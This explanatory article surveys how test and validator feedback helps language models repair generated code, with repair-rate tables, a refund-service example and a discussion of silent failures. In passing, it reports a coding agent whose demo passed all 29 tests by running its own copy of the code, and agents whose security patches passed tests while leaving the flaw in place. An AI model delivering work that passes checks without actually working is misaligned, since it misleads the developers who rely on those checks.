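# When test and validator feedback lets language models repair their own code, and when it does not

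## The repair loop and the two kinds of error

Large language models can write programs from a description in ordinary language, but the programs often contain mistakes. Many coding tools therefore run automatic checks on the program, send the model the results, and prompt it for a corrected version, repeating until the checks pass or the tool gives up. This cycle is called a repair loop. Simple code generators contain one, and so do coding agents, in which a model edits files, runs commands and works through a whole task with little human direction.

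How far a developer can trust a repair loop depends on which mistakes it corrects. One view is that loops deal well with small slips, such as a wrong number, and badly with faults in how a program fits together. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), a study of 86,726 faulty programs from seven models, states this without qualification: "Surface-level errors are fixable; structural errors are not." The claim has some merit, but it depends heavily on what "structural" means, and researchers use the word for quite different faults.

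### How the loop runs

Take a service that pays refunds for an online shop. Its specification has two rules. The service must refuse any payee on a sanctions list (people and companies that the law forbids it to pay), and it must refuse any refund that takes a customer's total for the day above 500. A developer hands this specification to a model, and the loop goes like this:

1. The model writes a first program.
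2. The tool checks it. Some checks are tests, which run the program on a chosen input and compare the result with an expected one. The rest are validators, a name for any automatic check other than a test that can reject a program, such as a compiler, a type checker, a schema check or a policy check.
3. If a check fails, the tool extracts the failure from the check's output and puts it into the model's next prompt.
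4. The model returns a revised program, and the tool checks again. Each such pass after the first attempt is one round.
5. The loop stops when every check passes, or when it has used up a fixed number of rounds.

Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, describe this cycle in tools for code generation, test generation and code translation. They point out that the limit on rounds, commonly three or five, is mostly a guess. Some limit is necessary because each repair can introduce a new fault, so the loop could run forever. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, gave the pattern its present form. They got general-purpose models to debug their own programs through prompting alone, whereas earlier repair systems had needed additional training.

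A silent failure is a program that passes every check but is still wrong. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model saw one test per problem while two more were hidden, so a program could pass the visible test and still be incorrect. An ordinary repair loop cannot fix a silent failure, because it starts another round only when a check fails.

### What the model receives after a failure

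The minimum feedback in a repair loop is whether the code is right or wrong. In their simplest variant, Chen and colleagues told the model only that its database query was wrong and asked it to fix the query.

Most loops send more, and the content depends on which check failed. A compiler gives the type of error and its location in the file. A program that crashes leaves an error trace, typically a list of the calls in progress when it stopped. A failing test may involve no crash, because the program ran to the end and produced the wrong answer. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), a study of models translating code between programming languages, therefore uses separate message templates. It sends the model the error text for compiler and runtime errors, and the input, expected output and actual output for a failed test. For the refund service, the input might be a request for 100 from a customer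 who has already received 450 today, the expected output a refusal, and the actual output a payment.

Static-analysis tools look for suspicious patterns in the program text without running it. *LLMLOOP* (Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) uses one called PMD, which has more than 400 built-in rules for flaws such as unused variables and empty error handlers. The system works through compiler errors, failing tests and static-analysis findings in separate loops, one after another. It then generates further tests and plants small errors in the program to see whether those tests catch them.

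The remaining kind of feedback is a critique from a model. Either the model that wrote the program or a different one reads the code and describes the suspected fault.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) recommends that a validator report where the failure occurred, what was observed and what was expected, and that it leave out anything that has not been established. More detail does not always help. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) tested repair on Java programs with planted faults. For compile-time faults, the repair rate with the compiler's message was not statistically better than with what the study calls simple feedback (94% against 92%). This may be because a model can often find a small planted fault by reading the program, whatever the message contains.

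### Outside feedback and rereading

Compiler messages, test results and static-analysis findings come from outside the model, unlike a critique that the model writes after rereading the code, and this difference matters a good deal.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, counts an observation as external only if it comes from outside the model run that produced the program. Test assertions and compiler diagnostics qualify, but a critique from a second model call qualifies only if that call had some independent observation to work from. In Jarmak's example, an agent changes a parser (a program that splits text into fields) because it has concluded that empty fields should be removed. Rereading the task may only strengthen that interpretation. A failing test that requires an empty field to keep its position contradicts it, so the next attempt can revise that specific assumption.

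Most of the experiments suggest that language models repair their work better with outside feedback than by rereading it. In a controlled study of small code models, *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) found that recovery was associated with facts obtained by running the program. Showing a model its failed code again added no outside information. *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025) tested repair on 48 failed software models, which are structured designs, not programs. Self-repair fixed 6, and repair with validation feedback fixed 28. Stronger language models still have trouble recognizing errors. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to accept or reject finished implementations, half of them wrong. The models were right 53% of the time. The sample was hard because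 an agent had already submitted each wrong implementation as done, but those are the mistakes that rereading would have to catch.

Rereading can help. Chen and colleagues improved results on database queries by 2–3%, with no tests available, by having the model explain its own query and compare the explanation with the question. The model did see rows that the query returned, but not whether they were right. *ReflexiCoder* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to correct its own code without outside checks at the time of use.

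Tests that the model writes for itself provide only partly external feedback. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025), an executor runs the program on such tests, so the actual output comes from running the code, but the expected output still comes from the model. If the model misreads the refund service's daily limit as a limit on each refund, it can make the same mistake in both the program and the tests, and the program will pass.

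### Three faulty refund services

A correct version of the service's main function could be as short as this:

```
def refund(customer, payee, amount):
    refuse_if_sanctioned(payee)
    if paid_today(customer) + amount > 500:
        raise Refused("daily limit")
    pay(payee, amount)
    record(customer, amount)
```

The function `refuse_if_sanctioned` stops the refund if the payee is on the list, `paid_today` looks up what the customer has already received that day, and `record` adds the new refund to that total. Suppose a model produces one of three faulty versions.

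- Version A compares the daily total with 5,000 instead of 500.
- Version B contains a correct `refuse_if_sanctioned`, but nothing calls it. The first line inside `refund` is missing.
- Version C compares each single refund with 500 and keeps no daily total. It has no `paid_today` and no `record`.

Version A contains a point error, a mistake at one identifiable place, such as a wrong constant, operator or name, in a program that otherwise has the right parts, correctly connected. Versions B and C contain structural mismatches, where the program's parts or connections differ from those the specification requires because a component or call is missing or a rule has the wrong form. The uncalled sanctions check in version B is also an unwired stage, a step that exists in the code but is not called on the path where it is needed.

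Unwired stages occur in practice. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) describes a test in which the company DryRun Security had three coding agents build two applications each. Every codebase defined rate-limiting middleware, a layer that caps how many requests a client may send, but no agent connected it to the application. In the game application, the agents also wrote correct login checks for ordinary web requests but failed to attach them to the WebSocket connections, a separate channel that stays open between browser and server. *Building to the Test* (2026) shows the same fault outside security. An agent delivered a software library along with a demo that passed all 29 tests. The demo still passed all 29 after the library's functions were emptied out, because it ran on its own copy of the code.

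The three refund services suggest that the term "structural mismatch" covers at least three separate difficulties, not simply bigger faults that are therefore harder to repair.

All three versions can compile and run, so those checks may not reveal the fault. A test that requests a single refund of 600 exposes version A, which pays it. Version C correctly refuses that request, and its fault appears only in a sequence such as two refunds of 300 on one day. Version B passes both of those tests and also one that calls `refuse_if_sanctioned` directly, since the function itself is correct. It fails only when a test runs a whole refund to a listed payee. Tests can also miss the point error in version A. If the only over-limit test requests 6,000, version A refuses it and looks correct.

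Failure messages also differ in how well they point to the error. A failed test on version A shows a payment where the specification requires a refusal, but gives no line number. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) notes that assertion errors in general carry little information about what the program computed wrongly, or why. Still, a model that looks for the daily limit will find 5,000 where the specification has 500. Version B has no faulty line. The message shows that a listed payee received money, which naturally draws attention to the sanctions function, but that function is correct. With version C, the message naturally leads to the comparison with 500, which is roughly the right place to look, although the number itself is correct.

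The last difficulty is whether a small edit can correct the program. Version A needs a new constant and version B needs one added line, so the length of the fix cannot define a structural mismatch. For version C, suppose a customer requests 300 twice on the same day. The service must pay the first refund and refuse the second, but a rule that checks only the amount gives both requests the same answer, whatever constant replaces 500. The program needs somewhere to store the day's refunds, a step that updates the record, and a comparison that uses it.

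If a repair loop fails on version B, it is probably because no test covered the path or because the message misled the model. Better tests or messages might be enough to fix version B, but they don't reduce the size of the correction that version C needs.

### Other meanings of "structural"

Studies of code repair do not share a definition of "structural error", and some apply the term to faults that are point errors by the definition above. Nogueira and colleagues count mismatched types, out-of-bounds array access and runaway recursion among structural errors. In one of their examples, the mistake is in a single identifiable place, where a Java loop reads the array element at position `i-2` without guarding against small values of `i`, and so tries to read position −1 when `i` is 1. They class a missing import, a line that makes outside code available to the program, as a surface error,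 yet they trace such errors to missing or badly integrated components, which makes a missing import more like version B than version A. Their data cover only solutions to self-contained contest problems, and only those that fail to compile or crash. All three refund services run and give wrong answers, so none would have entered the dataset, and the study's conclusion about structural errors does not show how a repair loop would handle them.

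Other papers use "structural" to refer to syntax. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* gives incomplete functions and mismatched indentation as examples of structural issues, and *COBOLAssist* (2026) calls a program structurally invalid when it lacks the END-IF markers that close conditional blocks in COBOL. The DryRun report, as Help Net Security describes it, uses "structural" for vulnerability types that recurred across agents and tasks, so there the word refers to frequency.

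Two other works use ideas much closer to structural mismatch. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026), which covers electronic circuits designed by models, separates faults in the format of the circuit file from faults in the circuit as a graph of connected parts. A correctly formatted file can still describe a circuit with no ground connection. In *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) define structural failures as violations of consistency rules across a whole repository (all of a project's files) that a tool can check without running the program. Their categories include web routes that lack the login check that every sibling route has, and middleware that no route uses, both similar to version B. Version C would not meet this definition, because its parts agree with one another and conflict only with the specification, so comparing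 the project's files with each other would not reveal the error.

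## How often repair succeeds, by round and by type of error

If repair loops correct point errors but fail on structural mismatches, repair rates should be higher for point errors. Researchers have measured repair rates for many models, by round and by type of error message. Most found that the majority of successful repairs happen in the first round or two, and that loops fix some kinds of failure far more often than others. The results are weaker evidence about structural mismatches, because most of the studies sorted failures by the message the program produced, and a missing stage can produce the same message as a wrong number.

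### Four rounds on short Python problems

The most detailed round-by-round figures come from Arimbur's *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, which covers seven models and two standard problem sets, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP Sanitized (257). For each problem, the model had to write a single Python function. If the first program failed its tests, the model had up to four repair rounds. Each repair prompt contained the problem, the last program and the error message. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

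| Model | HumanEval, first attempt | After 1 round | After 4 rounds | MBPP, first attempt | After 1 round | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 73.2 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 66.9 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 89.6 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 86.4 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 84.8 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 77.4 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 91.5 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 85.6 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 81.7 | 88.3 |
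| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 86.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 82.9 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 85.2 | 92.2 |

Every model improved on both sets, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. Both sets are easy by current standards. Arimbur also tried four of the models on 50 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, a harder set. All four improved, by 2 to 16 points, but none ended up solving more than 16% of the problems.

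Gains in percentage points are awkward to compare. Qwen3 solved 87.8% of HumanEval at the first attempt, so it could not have gained more than 12.2 points however well it repaired its code. A better measure is the share of still-failing programs that each round fixes. If $P_i$ is the share of problems solved after round $i$, and $P_0$ the share solved at the first attempt, the repair rate in round $i$ is

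$$h_i = \frac{P_i - P_{i-1}}{1 - P_{i-1}}$$

Llama 3.3 70B's pass rate on HumanEval rose from 82.9% to 89.6%, 90.9%, 92.7% and 93.3% over four rounds of repair. The first round fixed (89.6 − 82.9) / (100 − 82.9), or 39%, of the failing programs, and the next three fixed about 13%, 20% and 8% of those still failing before each round. The second figure is nearer 12% when calculated from the counts in the next table, because the percentages above are rounded. These counts are small, and adding them up for all seven models gives a smoother series.

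| Round | Llama 3.3 70B: fixed, of those still failing | All seven models: fixed, of those still failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 28 (39%) | 78 of 229 (34%) |
| 2 | 2 of 17 (12%) | 21 of 151 (14%) |
| 3 | 3 of 15 (20%) | 16 of 130 (12%) |
| 4 | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4 of 114 (4%) |

Over all four rounds, the models repaired 119 of the 229 programs, or 52%. Llama 3.1 8B repaired 30% of its failures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired 73%.

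The prompt also affects how much repair helps. When Arimbur asked Llama 3.3 70B to work out what the error showed, what caused it and how to fix it before writing any code, two rounds of repair added 12.2 points. When the prompt only asked the model to correct the function, they added 6.7. Some of that difference is noise, because the first-attempt score varied by up to 3 points between those runs even though the first prompt was identical.

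### Why later rounds fix less

The repair rate falls partly because the easy failures get fixed first. Suppose 100 programs have failed, and in every round each remaining program has a 60% chance of being fixed if it belongs to the easy half and a 5% chance if it belongs to the hard half. The share of remaining programs fixed falls from 33% in the first round to 21%, 13% and 9% in the next three, because more and more of those left are hard ones. A falling rate alone therefore doesn't show that the repair loop has gone wrong.

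The other possibility is that the model gets stuck, so that a later round is less likely to succeed than the first would have been on the same program. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, found signs of both. It tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four problem sets, in Python and Java, and generated several first programs for each task. A failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if another first program for the same task had passed than if all of them had failed, so recovery depended mainly on whether the model could already solve the task.

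About 38% of the runs that never recovered produced the same wrong program for ten attempts. That share was about 49% when the prompt included the full history of earlier attempts. Including the full history did not improve recovery overall, and it lowered recovery by 7.5 points on the competition-level problems. The first repair attempt accounted for 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed.

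The number of repair rounds worth running depends on the tool. Kiecker and colleagues tested three inexpensive models, Gemma-4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and gpt-4o-mini, in several tools, allowing up to ten rounds. The first three or four rounds brought most of the gain, and improvements were close to zero soon after rounds five to seven. In a code-translation tool, the first round raised the number of completed tasks by 32% on average and the second by only 1.5%. A plain chat-style loop for generating tests was still improving at round three. The pattern of gains across rounds varied more between tools than between models, which suggests that developers can't apply a sensible round limit from one tool to another.

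Newer models show a similar pattern when they work from their own diagnosis. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 each had five passes but solved most of the problems they solved at all within the first two. After that, they tended to return to the same places and make similar edits. More reasoning did not improve the patches, and it made them worse for most of the models, because they used up their token budget (the limit on how much text a model may produce) before writing any code.

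### What the first round repairs

A large gain in the first repair round can come from telling the model what the tests require rather than from debugging. Kiecker and colleagues ran OpenCodeInterpreter, a code-generation tool, with and without the tests in the first prompt. The first repair round raised the completion rate by 4.6% when the prompt included the tests and by 871% when it didn't. Without the tests in the prompt, the model first learned what they required from the feedback, so the "repair" largely supplied missing information. In later rounds the two versions behaved almost identically.

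Formatting can also inflate the gains from repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval, 17.1 points, but Arimbur attributes its low first score to reasoning text that sometimes interfered with extracting the code. The effect is clearer for Qwen3, which Arimbur tested with its reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, Qwen3 gained more from repair but finished lower, rising 14.0 points from 75.0% to 89.0%, compared with 4.9 points from 87.8% to 92.7% with reasoning off.

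*Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest rates for recent models. Coding agents built websites from deliberately vague requests, a second agent tried out each site in a browser, and a model turned the failures into comments for the next version. Over three versions, GPT-5.4 went from 56.6% of the weighted checks to 82.1% and then 90.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 55.7% to 82.4% and then 89.4%. For GPT-5.4, that is 59% of the outstanding checks in the first revision and 45% in the second. However, the coding agent never saw the detailed requirements, so here too the comments told it about features as well as faults. The evaluation also skipped any check whose prerequisite had failed, so one repair could allow several more checks to pass. GPT-5.4 still completed only 52% of the projects in full.

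### Repair compared with a fresh attempt

A model may succeed on a second attempt just because it tried again. To show that the feedback helped, a study has to compare repair with resampling, which means discarding the failed program and generating a new one from the task description. Olausson and colleagues argued in 2024, using older models, that repair often does no better than extra samples.

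Arimbur compared repair with resampling for four models on HumanEval, allowing five attempts for each method. Resampling scored higher for the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B (79.9% against 76.8%). Repair scored higher for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%), and the two methods tied at 92.7% for Qwen3. The difference for the 70B model is four problems. Arimbur also set the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, to zero for repair and 0.8 for resampling, so the feedback may not explain all of the differences.

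Repair used fewer tokens in all four cases, for example 112,000 against 231,000 for Llama 3.3 70B. The saving probably comes mainly from when each method stopped. The repair loop ended at the first success, whereas the score for resampling assumes five programs for every problem. On that assumption, the 70B model wrote 236 programs under repair and 820 under resampling, or about 475 and 280 tokens per program. Resampling might well have used fewer tokens than repair if it had also stopped as soon as a program passed.

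*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) used a better-controlled design to test three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 Python problems from a version of MBPP with extra tests. Each failed problem got up to eight retries, all at the same temperature, and every method stopped on success. Some retries started afresh. Others showed the model its failed program, either with the actual test output or, as a placebo, with only a notice that the program was wrong. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

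| Model size | No retry | Fresh attempts | Failed program and bare notice | Failed program and test output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 |

For the smallest model, retrying with test output appears to add 12.2 points over no retry, but it scores 6.1 points lower than fresh attempts. The difference between real test output and the placebo was not statistically significant at any model size. However, *Falsification, Not Exposure*, which also studied small models, found that recovery was associated with facts from running the program, so this point remains in dispute. Fresh attempts were also the cheapest method at every size.

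Verma attributes this to anchoring, meaning that a model that sees its failed program tends to make only small edits to it. Of the retries that included the old program, 33–68% were nearly identical to it, compared with 2–14% of fresh attempts. Anchoring should matter most when the first program has the wrong form, as with version C of the refund service, which has no daily total to correct. Verma did not sort failures by whether the program had the wrong form, so this is a guess.

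Showing a model the failed program does less harm as models improve. Across six configurations from two model families, it lowered the success rate by 13.8 points for the weakest model, which initially solved 20% of problems, and by 1.9 points for the strongest, which initially solved 71%. That fits Arimbur's finding that larger models do at least as well with repair. The comparison is still unresolved for agents working on real repositories. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gave an agent four rounds on each of 55 GitHub issues, with either no information about the last attempt, the previous patch alone, or the patch and the tests that still failed. The experiment was too small to show whether results differed between the three conditions. In pilot runs, improvement had already dropped sharply after the first round.

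### Repair rates by type of error

Arimbur also sorted the HumanEval failures by the type of exception Python raised. The models repaired about 77% of name errors, in which a program uses a name it never defines, and about 66% of syntax errors. They repaired only about 45% of assertion errors, in which the program runs but gives a wrong answer. Assertion errors were also the most common first failure for all seven models. On the shorter MBPP problems, the models repaired about 63% of assertion errors, so the repair rate for the same type of exception can differ between benchmarks.

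Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, found a similar ordering on harder problems. They gave four models up to ten attempts at the 32 LeetCode problems the models had failed most often, with feedback from LeetCode's judge. The models fixed 15 of 17 compile errors, about a third of wrong answers and about a fifth of the programs that ran out of time. Zhang and Kothari conclude that syntactic and runtime errors are easy to fix and that logical and algorithmic ones are hard. Their conclusion about runtime errors holds for Python, where the models fixed 24 of 29, but in Java they fixed 4 of 17, largely because GPT-4.1-mini fixed none of its ten.

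The repair rate also depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer, fixed 52–60% of wrong answers, compared with 24–31% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini, which do not. A type of error that one model rarely fixes may therefore be fairly easy for another to fix.

Average success rates combine errors that need different kinds of repair, as two cases from Zhang and Kothari suggest. On one problem, o4-mini's program was nearly right. It computed a minimum cost by testing a short list of candidate values, but the list was incomplete. The model extended the list twice and passed every test on the third attempt. On another problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a program that was too slow and apparently needed a different method. All ten attempts ran out of time because none of the revisions made the algorithm efficient enough.

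The slow program also shows a weakness in the measure. Zhang and Kothari count an error as fixed if the next attempt passes more tests, even if it still fails. DeepSeek-R1's fourth attempt passed 99.56% of the tests, its fifth 99.85% and its sixth 99.56% again. By that rule, the model fixed an error at the fifth attempt, though it never solved the problem. The totals also include a failure from every attempt, so one problem that the model keeps failing can add ten to the count and lower the rate.

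Nogueira and colleagues report separately how often the models removed an error and how often they fully corrected the program. Their figures undercut their statement that surface errors are fixable and structural ones are not. After feedback, 80% of programs with a missing import no longer had that error, but only 12.4% passed all their tests. For mismatched types, which the study calls structural, the models removed the error in 66% of cases and fully corrected 7.8%. The models did better on missing imports, as expected, but most of those programs still failed. For crashes at run time, the models fully corrected fewer than 10% in every category.

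Repair rates for a given type of error are hard to apply from one study to another because they depend on the model, the task and the definition of "repaired". Arimbur's models repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, models fully corrected far fewer programs with similar errors: 5.3% of those with an undeclared variable and 7.9% of those that called an undeclared function. Those models had at most two further attempts instead of four, were mostly small or old, and wrote contest solutions in C, C++, Java and Rust.

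### What the type of exception leaves out

None of these categories separates point errors from structural mismatches. Each of the three faulty refund services fails a test by making a payment it should refuse, so in Python all three would normally count as assertion errors. The repair rate of about 45% for that category is an average over both kinds of error in unknown proportions. It could result from models repairing nearly all of the wrong constants and almost none of the missing stages, or from repairing both equally often.

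A structural mismatch can also appear as a name error. If the refund function calls `paid_today` but the model never wrote that function, Python reports a name error. Arimbur notes that name errors typically come from incomplete code. Name errors, the category with the highest repair rate, may therefore include a fair number of missing parts, and models may supply a missing part readily when the error message includes its name. They get no such message about an unwired stage, because Python raises no error for a function that nothing calls.

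The tasks also leave little room for structural faults. HumanEval, MBPP and LeetCode problems mostly ask for one function or one small class. They have no routes, middleware or second entry point that might bypass a check, so a model has few opportunities to build a correct component and leave it disconnected. It can still choose the wrong algorithm, and the programs that ran out of time are probably the closest thing in these data to a structural mismatch. These studies count a program as "solved" if it passes the supplied tests, so they count silent failures as successes. Most of the round-by-round tables also leave out damage that repairs do to working code.

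### Coding agents on whole repositories

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 61 tasks where structural faults can occur. Each task extends an existing software project in several stages. When an agent's first response to a stage failed the hidden checks, the agent received a report of the failure and could revise its work up to twice.

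The agents repaired only 113 of 733 failed stages (15.4%). They recovered 95 (13.0%) with the first revision and 18 of the remaining 638 (about 3%) with the second. GPT-6 Astra recovered 7 of 58 stages, all with the first revision, and GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 4 of 47. Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest rates, about 25%.

Several features of this experiment lower the recovery rate, so the rate does not show that repair has become harder for newer models. Each response was a complete agent session in which the model could run commands and correct its own work, so a stage counted as failed only if faults remained after any repairs the agent made itself. Stronger models also fail fewer stages, and the ones they do fail are presumably harder. A stage passes only if every requirement so far is met, so one early fault that the agent never fixes makes all the later stages fail too. TypeScript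 projects accounted for 354 of the 733 failures but only 14 of the recoveries. Without them the rate is 26%, and for Go projects alone it is 36%.

Agents completed 51.6% of the tasks without failure reports and 64.1% when reports were available. Some of that difference is due to chance, much as Verma's comparison would suggest. In 119 cases, a model completed a task only in the run where reports were available, but in 57 of those cases it succeeded without receiving one.

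Repair can succeed much more often on security-sensitive tasks when the feedback includes a concrete failing case. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini received inputs that showed what was wrong with its program. The share of its programs that were both correct and secure on the CWEval benchmark rose from 60% in round one to 86.5% by round five, with almost no drop between rounds. Feedback from a static analyser produced much smaller gains.

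Feng and colleagues also assigned a main cause to each of the 263 failed runs, using categories much closer to the structure of the code than Python's exceptions are. Wrong behaviour or a wrong interface detail was the main cause in 70 runs, and code that would not build or run was the main cause in 69. In 57 runs (22%), the agent had written the required logic but the real interface did not use it, which is the same failure as the unwired stage. In another 39 runs (15%), different parts of the program kept inconsistent versions of the same information.

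These last two faults are both structural, but only inconsistent state was concentrated in the tasks that no model completed. This fault, in which components disagree, made up 3% of failures on tasks that at least one model completed and 32% on the nine that none did. Disconnected logic made up 21% and 22%, so it looks like an ordinary fault that occurs on easy and hard tasks alike. With only nine tasks in the harder group, one or two unusual projects could account for much of the concentration of inconsistent state. The counts also cover only faults that remained at the end, not those that agents fixed along the way, so they don't give a repair rate for either fault.

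## Whether tests and validators reveal the error

Repair rates cover only programs that failed a check, so they leave out first attempts that are wrong but pass every check. The model gets no feedback prompting it to repair them.

Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, express this as a function. If $e$ is the record of a program's run, a loop that relies on execution errors sends the model the feedback

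$$\phi(e) = \begin{cases} \text{the error trace} & \text{if the run failed} \\ \emptyset & \text{if the run succeeded} \end{cases}$$

When a program runs without an error, the feedback is the same whether its answer is right or wrong. The programs in this study were inputs for solvers, which search for an answer that satisfies a set of formal rules. If the model omits a rule, the solver still returns an answer, but to a problem with fewer rules than the user posed. Of the 1,495 wrong first attempts, 1,230 (82%) ran without an error. The share was 39% for constraint problems, 88% for logic problems and 100% for planning problems. Defective benchmark questions account for 116 of the planning failures, but the overall share is still 81% without them.

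A repair loop that used only solver errors raised accuracy by 10.7 points on constraint problems. It made no difference on logic and planning problems, where nearly every wrong program ran without errors, so the loop had almost no feedback to use. Circuit simulators can miss mistakes in the same way, since a circuit can simulate without errors even when part of it is disconnected.

Most software has tests as well as error messages, and a good test reveals failures that produce no error message. Whether a test reveals a particular fault depends on the inputs the developer chose and how much of the program the test runs.

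### The refund services under an ordinary test suite

Suppose a developer tests the three faulty refund services with a suite that looks reasonable. It has a unit test for each function in isolation. It tests the daily limit by requesting one refund of 600, which the service should refuse. It also runs one ordinary refund of 100 from start to finish. The last two rows of the table are tests the developer did not write.

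| Test | Version A (limit of 5,000) | Version B (never calls its sanctions check) | Version C (no daily total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test of each function | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| One refund of 600 | **Fails** | Passes | Passes |
| One ordinary refund of 100 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| *Missing:* refund of 100 to a listed payee | Passes | **Fails** | Passes |
| *Missing:* two refunds of 300 on one day | **Fails** | Passes | **Fails** |

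The repair loop starts only on version A. Versions B and C go to the customer without repair, although one pays people on the sanctions list and the other pays any total in instalments.

Each missing test takes a few lines. The pair of refunds exposes both version A and version C, so it tests the daily limit better than the single refund of 600. Both tests follow from the two rules in the specification, but a developer who goes through the code function by function could easily miss both.

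The result for version C assumes that the developer wrote unit tests only for functions the program has. If the developer had settled the design first and written a unit test for `paid_today`, version C would fail immediately with a message naming the missing function. Tests written against a fixed design can therefore reveal a missing component, but they don't reveal the missing call in version B, because every component it needs is there and works.

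Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, would not reveal the error in version B either. The unit test runs the sanctions function and the refund tests run every line of `refund`, so the coverage report shows 100%. Without the unit test, the report would show that no refund had reached the sanctions function.

Similar faults occur when agents rebuild command-line programs from scratch. Common ones listed in *SpecFirst* (2026) include an option that the program reads but never acts on, and a subcommand that appears in the help text but that the program rejects. A unit test of the code that reads options would miss the first fault, but a test that runs the real command and checks the option's effect would catch it.

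Security faults often go undetected because the tests use only harmless inputs. In an example from *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to repair code that built a shell command from outside input, which lets an attacker run their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place, and the patch passed because no test contained an attack.

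Bai and colleagues ran seven agent frameworks on security tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs. The agent had left out a required security control in 48% of these failures, introduced a new vulnerability in 31%, and implemented an incomplete defence in 21%. Some frameworks included a second model as a reviewer, but these reviewers did not stop the failures.

All seven frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents. It also leaves out some failures, because the researchers reviewed a patch by hand only if a static analyser or a risk score had flagged it. Both worked largely by finding dangerous operations in the code, and a patch that omits a permission check may not contain any.

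### Eight kinds of structural failure

Mothukuri and Parizi tried to measure how often structural faults get past ordinary checks. Their tool represents a repository as a set of graphs that show, for example, which files import which and which guards protect each route (a web address that the program answers). It then looks for broken consistency rules. They applied it to 336 pieces of code that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for 60 tasks from ten open-source projects, and to 43 outside repositories written largely by AI.

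| Category | What is wrong | Found in 336 generations | Found in 43 repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource coherence | The code needs a file or data field that does not exist, or a function can end without returning the value it promises | 29 | 270 |
| Cross-file contracts | Two files disagree, for example about the name of a field | 18 | 5 |
| Build and configuration | The code reads a setting that the project never declares | 12 | 148 |
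| Dependency hallucination | The code imports a package that does not exist or that the project does not declare | 3 | 474 |
| Phantom internal API | The code calls an internal function that does not exist or does not work that way | 3 | 177 |
| Symbol resolution | The code uses a name that nothing in the project defines | 2 | 62 |
| Control flow | Some code can never run, or a loop can never end | 0 | 16 |
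| Security structure | A route lacks a guard that it needs | 0 | 0 |

The tool found 67 failures in 42 of the 336 generations. Type checkers caught two, both functions that could end without returning a value. Tests, security scanners and simple text searches caught none, so the standard checks missed 65 of the 67 (97%). Failures were most frequent in tasks that spanned several layers of a project, at about 45 per 100 generations, compared with 16 for single-file tasks and 13 for other multi-file tasks.

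The 97% is a share of the faults that this tool found, not the chance that a structural fault escapes notice. Mothukuri and Parizi designed much of the tool for faults that existing checkers handle badly, and the count omits any fault that a test would catch but the tool would miss.

The zero for tests is also weaker evidence than it looks. The evaluation examined the generated code before anyone had built the environment it needs to run, and the paper groups test execution with the static checks, so the tests may have run little of the new code. A Python program that reads an undeclared setting in the way the tool checks for will crash when a test reaches that line, so an end-to-end test should catch many of these failures.

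The researchers manually verified all 20 findings in the configuration, dependency, internal-API and symbol categories. For the other 47, they relied on repeatedly refining the detectors to remove false alarms, and they list an independent audit as future work.

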